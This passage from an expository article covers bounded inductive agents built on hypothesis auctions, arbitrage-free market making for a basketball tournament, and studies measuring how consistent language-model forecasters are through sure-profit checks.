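The prices after the first update are as incoherent as possible, because the first sentence implies the second. A trader could sell a share of the first for $1, get a share of the second for nothing, and profit by at least $1 whatever color the sky is. The code allows these prices because the supplied trader doesn't make that trade. If the only trader buys a share of some sentence whenever its price is below 80 cents, a price of 80 cents is acceptable whether the sentence is true or false.

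None of this contradicts the theory, which allows any prices on two days. But two updates are too few to measure how fast prices converge, and the theory doesn't provide that rate either. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a more informative experiment. It would use a limited subject area and a collection of traders that run in constant or linear time, and it would search for roughly stable prices with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves prices in small steps. They considered it an open empirical question whether the resulting system would learn to respect logical patterns.

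### Replacing the market with an auction

A reasoner that only has to make decisions can avoid the search for prices altogether. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers an agent that faces a series of decisions. In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Hypotheses take the place of traders. Each consists of a recommended option and a promised reward for that option.

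The agent has to meet two conditions. The first is that it doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run. If e_t is its estimate in round t and r_t is its reward, then for every margin ε > 0, the average

[(e_1 − r_1) + … + (e_T − r_T)] / T

must eventually stay below ε. The second condition concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent may keep rejecting such a hypothesis only if it has tested it by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent that meets both conditions a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

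In one example, the agent can take a sure reward of x_t in round t or bet on the binary digit of π at position 2^t. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and predicts a reward of exactly x_t. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x_t.

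Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If no quick method predicts the digits, this hypothesis earns about 0.5 per test, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimates must therefore end up close to or above the larger of x_t and 0.5. Since the agent can't overestimate on average, its average reward must be about as high. So in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, it must bet when x_t is clearly below 0.5 and take the sure reward when x_t is clearly above 0.5.

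Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. Its bid becomes the agent's estimate. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one with a bad record eventually gets another chance. In their example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n.

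The agent only has to find the highest of finitely many bids, so it needs no stable prices or truth assignments. If the hypotheses take about g(t) steps in round t, the agent takes about g(t) × q(t) steps, where q can grow as slowly as we like.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it can't do quite as well as g(t) itself. If it did, some hypothesis could use the same number of steps to work out the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it. (The proof assumes that the agent has at least two options and an estimate below 1 in infinitely many rounds.)

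Unlike the logical induction criterion, this construction limits the agent's total overestimation after any given number of rounds. The total never exceeds the allowance distributed so far. With the allowance above, that limit is about 16 by round 10,000, or an average of 0.0016 per round.

The second condition can take far longer to have any effect. Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends an option that always pays 0.40, hypothesis 10 recommends one that always pays 0.50, and both promise exactly those rewards. No other hypothesis makes a bid. Hypothesis 10 can't win the auction until it has saved more than 0.40 from its allowance, and until then the agent keeps choosing the worse option. A larger allowance shortens the wait but permits more overestimation:

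| Allowance for hypothesis i in round n | First test of hypothesis 10 | Limit on average overestimation by round 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(n × i²) | about round 10^17 | 0.0016 |
| 1/(√n × i²) | about round 430 | 0.033 |

Both allowances satisfy the conditions of the proof. Even with the larger one, a hypothesis in 1,000th place would be delayed about 40 billion rounds in the same situation. As with LIA's traders, the delay depends on the order of the list.

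The agent also avoids the main source of delay in logical induction, because it receives each reward before its next decision. In the example with π, this requires somebody to calculate the digit at position 2^t as soon as the agent bets on it. The auction does not remove the need to wait for a long proof.

An agent can satisfy both conditions and still make some errors forever, such as choosing the worst option in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because these rounds become too rare to affect the average. Its estimates don't have to be coherent, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could make them so. They also state that no theory can tell us at what odds to bet on a single statement such as Goldbach's conjecture. Even on binary digits of π, their agent has to bet at even odds only in the long run.

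### Coherent prices for a basketball tournament

Operators of real prediction markets face the problem of keeping prices coherent, and traders don't always solve it for them. *Designing a Combinatorial Financial Options Market* (2021) reports that Rothschild and Pennock found persistent arbitrage opportunities between exchanges that offered logically related bets.

Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, extracted 88,000 trades from a play-money market that Yahoo ran on the 2010 US men's college basketball tournament. The trades covered 5,000 different bets, such as "Duke wins more games than Cornell". The tournament had 64 teams and 63 games, so there were 2^63 possible outcomes, or about 9 quintillion.

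A program called a market maker sells all the shares in such a market and raises the price of a bet as people buy it. For a set of outcomes of which exactly one will happen, a standard rule is

p_i = e^(θ_i) / (e^(θ_1) + e^(θ_2) + …),

where θ_i is the number of shares of outcome i sold so far. These prices always add up to $1. The operator could use one such rule for the number of games Duke wins and another for Cornell. This is fast, but it ignores the connection between the teams. If both won their first four games, they would meet in the fifth round, so they can't both win five. Suppose the separate rules price "Duke wins at least five games" at 60 cents and the same bet on Cornell at 55. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.15 and will owe at most $1.

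Removing every arbitrage opportunity from a prediction market while limiting the operator's losses is #P-hard in the worst case, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) describes a faster method by Dudík and others, which the PredictWise election market has used. The market maker checks a list of linear constraints, such as "these two prices add up to at most $1". When prices violate a constraint, the market maker makes the profitable trade itself, which moves the prices so that they satisfy the constraint again.

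In some markets, the linear constraints remove all arbitrage. *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities* (2021) considers one such type, in which traders bet on whether a number will fall within a given range. In one of its examples, a bet costs 50 cents, while two bets that together cover the same outcomes cost 60 cents in total. The market maker corrects the difference and passes the profit on to the trader.

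In general, constraints on prices remove only part of the arbitrage. Take three $1 bets, at most one of which can pay out, and suppose the constraints require any two of their prices to add up to at most $1. Prices of 50 cents each satisfy every constraint, but a trader can sell all three bets for $1.50 and will owe at most $1. Somebody has to think of the missing constraint, that all three prices add up to at most $1, and work out similar ones for each new type of bet.

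Kroer and colleagues use integer programming to find arbitrage that the constraints miss. An integer program looks for the best solution in which certain quantities are whole numbers, here 1 for each bet that pays out and 0 for each that doesn't. In the example with three events, the only valid solutions are that none happens or that exactly one does. Coherent prices are weighted averages of valid solutions, so three prices of 50 cents are incoherent. The algorithm repeatedly uses a solver to find a valid solution that would bring the average closer to the market's current prices, and adds it to the average. It measures the remaining distance by the amount of arbitrage, which is the profit a trader could lock in at the current prices.

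Integer programs can be very slow to solve, so Kroer and colleagues recommend using the linear constraints first and the solver only when those constraints can't remove much more. In their experiments on the tournament data, the full method gave more accurate forecasts than linear constraints alone once it ran fast enough to be practical. Its first phase uses the solver to find bets that completed games have already decided. This phase was fast even for the largest problems and improved on linear constraints even when the rest was too slow.

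A tournament also becomes easier to price as it goes on, whereas the list of sentences a logical inductor must price keeps growing. After the first round, 31 games remain and the number of possible outcomes falls to about 2 billion. After the second, 15 games remain and there are 32,768 possible outcomes.

Even perfectly coherent prices can be far from the truth. The three sentences "prg(30) is 0", "prg(30) is 1" and "prg(30) is 2" have only three valid solutions, which an integer program can describe at once. Prices of 33⅓ cents each are coherent, and so are 98 cents, 1 cent and 1 cent. The linear constraints and the solver are not enough to determine which sentence is true unless somebody adds the steps of the program's calculation. If that calculation is too long to carry out, a false sentence can stay at 98 cents.

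## Language-model forecasters tested for consistency

AI language models now forecast about as well as expert humans, but the answers to many forecasting questions won't be known for years. Researchers can test a model sooner by asking it related questions and checking whether a trader could make a guaranteed profit from its answers. Logical induction also judges a reasoner by what traders can win from it, but it counts only unlimited winnings, while these tests count any guaranteed profit on a handful of questions. The researchers also don't have to wait for proofs of how the questions are related, because they wrote them to be related in known ways.

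### Measuring a sure profit

Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.6 and its negation a probability of 0.6. A trader who sells one share of each at 60 cents receives $1.20 and will owe $1 whichever is true, for a profit of 20 cents.

Selling twice as many shares would double the profit, so the measure needs a limit on the number of shares traded. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) limits the trader to buying or selling one share in total. Selling half a share of each then earns 10 cents. The largest sure profit under this limit equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecasts, where distance is the largest change in any one probability. Here both probabilities have to move by 0.1, to 0.5.

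Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead imagine a market maker that changes its prices as people trade, as in the basketball market. A trader who moves the price of a statement from p to q earns log q − log p dollars if it is true and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it is false. In the example, the best trade moves both prices to 0.5. If the statement is true, the trader loses 0.182 on it and gains 0.223 on its negation, for a profit of about 4 cents. The profit is the same if the statement is false. In general, if the statement has probability a and its negation has probability b, the sure profit is

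−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

A model fails a check if this profit is 0.01 or more, which is about the profit possible when it gives a statement and its negation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is also 0.1 away from 1, but they allow a profit of about 0.057.

### Ten checks on eight models

Paleka and colleagues started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions generated from news articles, all with known answers. The language model GPT-4o combined them into sets of related questions for ten consistency checks. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, then answered each question separately.

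The table gives results for four of the checks. The failure rates are for o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time. The correlations are between each forecaster's average sure profit and its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes (1 or 0). Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. Each cell gives the figure for questions from forecasting sites, then the figure for news questions.

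| Check | What consistency requires | o1-mini's failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same probability | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Conjunction | "P and Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

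For all ten checks combined, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. These are only slightly higher than the correlations between error rates on a general-knowledge exam and the same Brier scores, which were 0.55 and 0.38. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the link to stronger models being better at both tasks. They also left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25 and would pass the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly.

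Newer models show a similar pattern. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a stock's next daily return falling in a certain range. The average sure profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while the Brier scores varied by only about 10%, from 0.197 to 0.216. The models still ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, with a correlation of 0.91.

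### Removing the arbitrage

The calculation that finds the trader's best profit also produces a consistent set of probabilities, and a forecaster could give those as its answers instead. Paleka and colleagues built such a forecaster on top of GPT-4o-mini. It generates related questions, gets the model's forecasts for them, and adjusts the forecasts to remove the arbitrage. The adjustment made the forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy.

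Adjusted forecasts can still fail the consistency check used to adjust them. Suppose the model gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase of it 0.6, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. The forecaster compares each question with its own paraphrase, so the adjusted forecast is about 0.55 for the original question and about 0.65 for the first paraphrase.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how adjusting forecasts for consistency can spoil a good one. A model gives a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance that they win by at least 5%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the right probabilities were 40% and 30%, the adjustment made a correct first forecast wrong.

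Dragonevskiy (2026) explains in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that moving to the nearest consistent forecasts always lowers the total squared error across the two questions, by at least the sum of the squared changes. Here that sum is only 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. If the candidate loses, the total squared error falls from 0.41 to 0.405. A small inconsistency therefore guarantees only a small improvement, however wrong the forecasts are.

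Yuan and colleagues compared several ways to adjust forecasts that GPT-5.1, with web search, made on questions published between May and July 2026. Their own method trains a smaller language model to read the forecasts for related questions, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise all the forecasts.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Reduction in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | 100% |
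| Language model without special training | +4.0% | 100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | 42–53% |
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | 83–86% |

Averaging ten runs removed about half of the inconsistency but improved accuracy more than removing all of it did. Without access to the reasoning, the trained model's improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the gain came from the evidence in the reasoning.

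### One statement with several prices

A logical inductor has one price for each sentence on each day, whereas a language model's probability depends on how it is asked. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested the model Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. When they took the probability that the model's first word would be "yes", the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. When they asked the model to write down a probability, the average difference was 0.122. With the first method, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs.

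Andrews and Sarkar found that a note mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less consistent. Asking for all 14 probabilities in one request removed almost all of the inconsistency.

Dragonevskiy proves that some of this inconsistency can come from the training goal, which is to predict text. Suppose half of the writers in the training data assert φ, the other half deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. A perfect predictor might then give φ a probability of 60% after a question in one style and 40% after the same question in the other. A trader can buy a $1 bet on φ for 40 cents and sell it for 60, for a sure profit. More data of the same kind doesn't remove the inconsistency, because both answers correctly predict what the writers would say. They are inconsistent only as probabilities of φ, because the style of the question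 doesn't affect whether φ is true.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training the model Qwen3-8B on forecasting questions reduced the sure profit available from its forecasts by 15% overall and by 75% on conjunctions, but worsened its results on negation. The test used questions that Paleka and colleagues wrote about events up to 2028.

### Confidence about open conjectures

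Mathematics offers a stricter test, because a computer can check a proof. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that applies calculus to curved spaces. The model had to choose problems that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two sessions, and give a probability for each. The researchers removed 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated. The model then had about three weeks to work on the other 87.

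| Stated probability of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 |

The stated probabilities imply about 54 solutions, but the model found nine. The proof-checking program Lean verified all nine, though some of the proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. The probabilities were still useful for ranking, since a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time.

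Because the model chose the problems itself, the list probably favors those whose difficulty it had underestimated. The results provide no information about problems to which it would have given a probability below 50%. The nine solutions are also not independent, because some of the problems were closely linked and were solved by the same argument.

These are probabilities that the model will settle a conjecture, not that the conjecture is true. A mathematician can be nearly certain that a conjecture is true and equally certain that they can't prove it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that real prediction markets on such questions often have the same problem and end up predicting whether somebody will find a proof.

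For a logical inductor, the closest equivalent is the price of "a proof or refutation of φ arrives by day n", which is settled by day n even if φ stays open. The study therefore found large errors in the model's predictions about its own prospects, but not about whether the conjectures were true. The model left 75 of them open. To measure how long a model stays wrong about a conjecture, researchers would have to keep asking it for the probability that the conjecture is true until a proof or refutation arrived.

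### Whether the theorems apply

Nobody has shown that a language model satisfies the logical induction criterion. A model that never changes can't satisfy it, because Diffractor's argument rules out constant prices. Developers replace their models, but no finite number of tests can show whether a series of models would satisfy the criterion. Any finite record of forecasts could be the early prices of a logical inductor, even one with 0.6 for both a statement and its negation.

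So users of language models can't rely on the guarantees for logical inductors. A model might keep doubting each new theorem in a list, however many of the earlier ones people prove. The limits on logical inductors don't automatically apply to language models either. For example, a logical inductor over PA can never become certain that PA is consistent, but a language model can give that statement a probability of 1 and be right.

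The self-referential sentence from the discussion of deadlines applies to any forecaster whose probabilities a program can compute. This includes a language model whose weights and random choices are fixed. However, the sentence implies nothing about the model's errors on ordinary conjectures.

Passing every consistency check doesn't make a forecaster accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. When Dragonevskiy trained language models against traders that looked for sure profits, half of the training runs in one experiment ended with consistent but uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration fixed this in small models, but a model with 7 billion parameters became almost perfectly consistent while giving most statements probabilities close to 0 or 1.

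Consistency checks can expose an error in a theorem's probability if the tester asks about enough of the proof. Dragonevskiy shows that if a forecaster's probabilities respect every step of a proof, the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that the premises are false. Suppose a 20-step proof starts from one premise and adds another at each step, and the model gives each premise 99%. The 21 premises each have a 1% probability of being false, so the conclusion must have a probability of at least 79%. If the model gives it 30%, a trader can make a sure profit. With 100 such steps, the sum exceeds 100%, and even a probability of 0 for the conclusion can be consistent with the rest.

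The tester needs the proof to run this test, because until someone finds it, nobody knows which statements to ask about. A model that gives the theorem 30% and its negation 70% passes the negation check, since the two probabilities add up to 100%.
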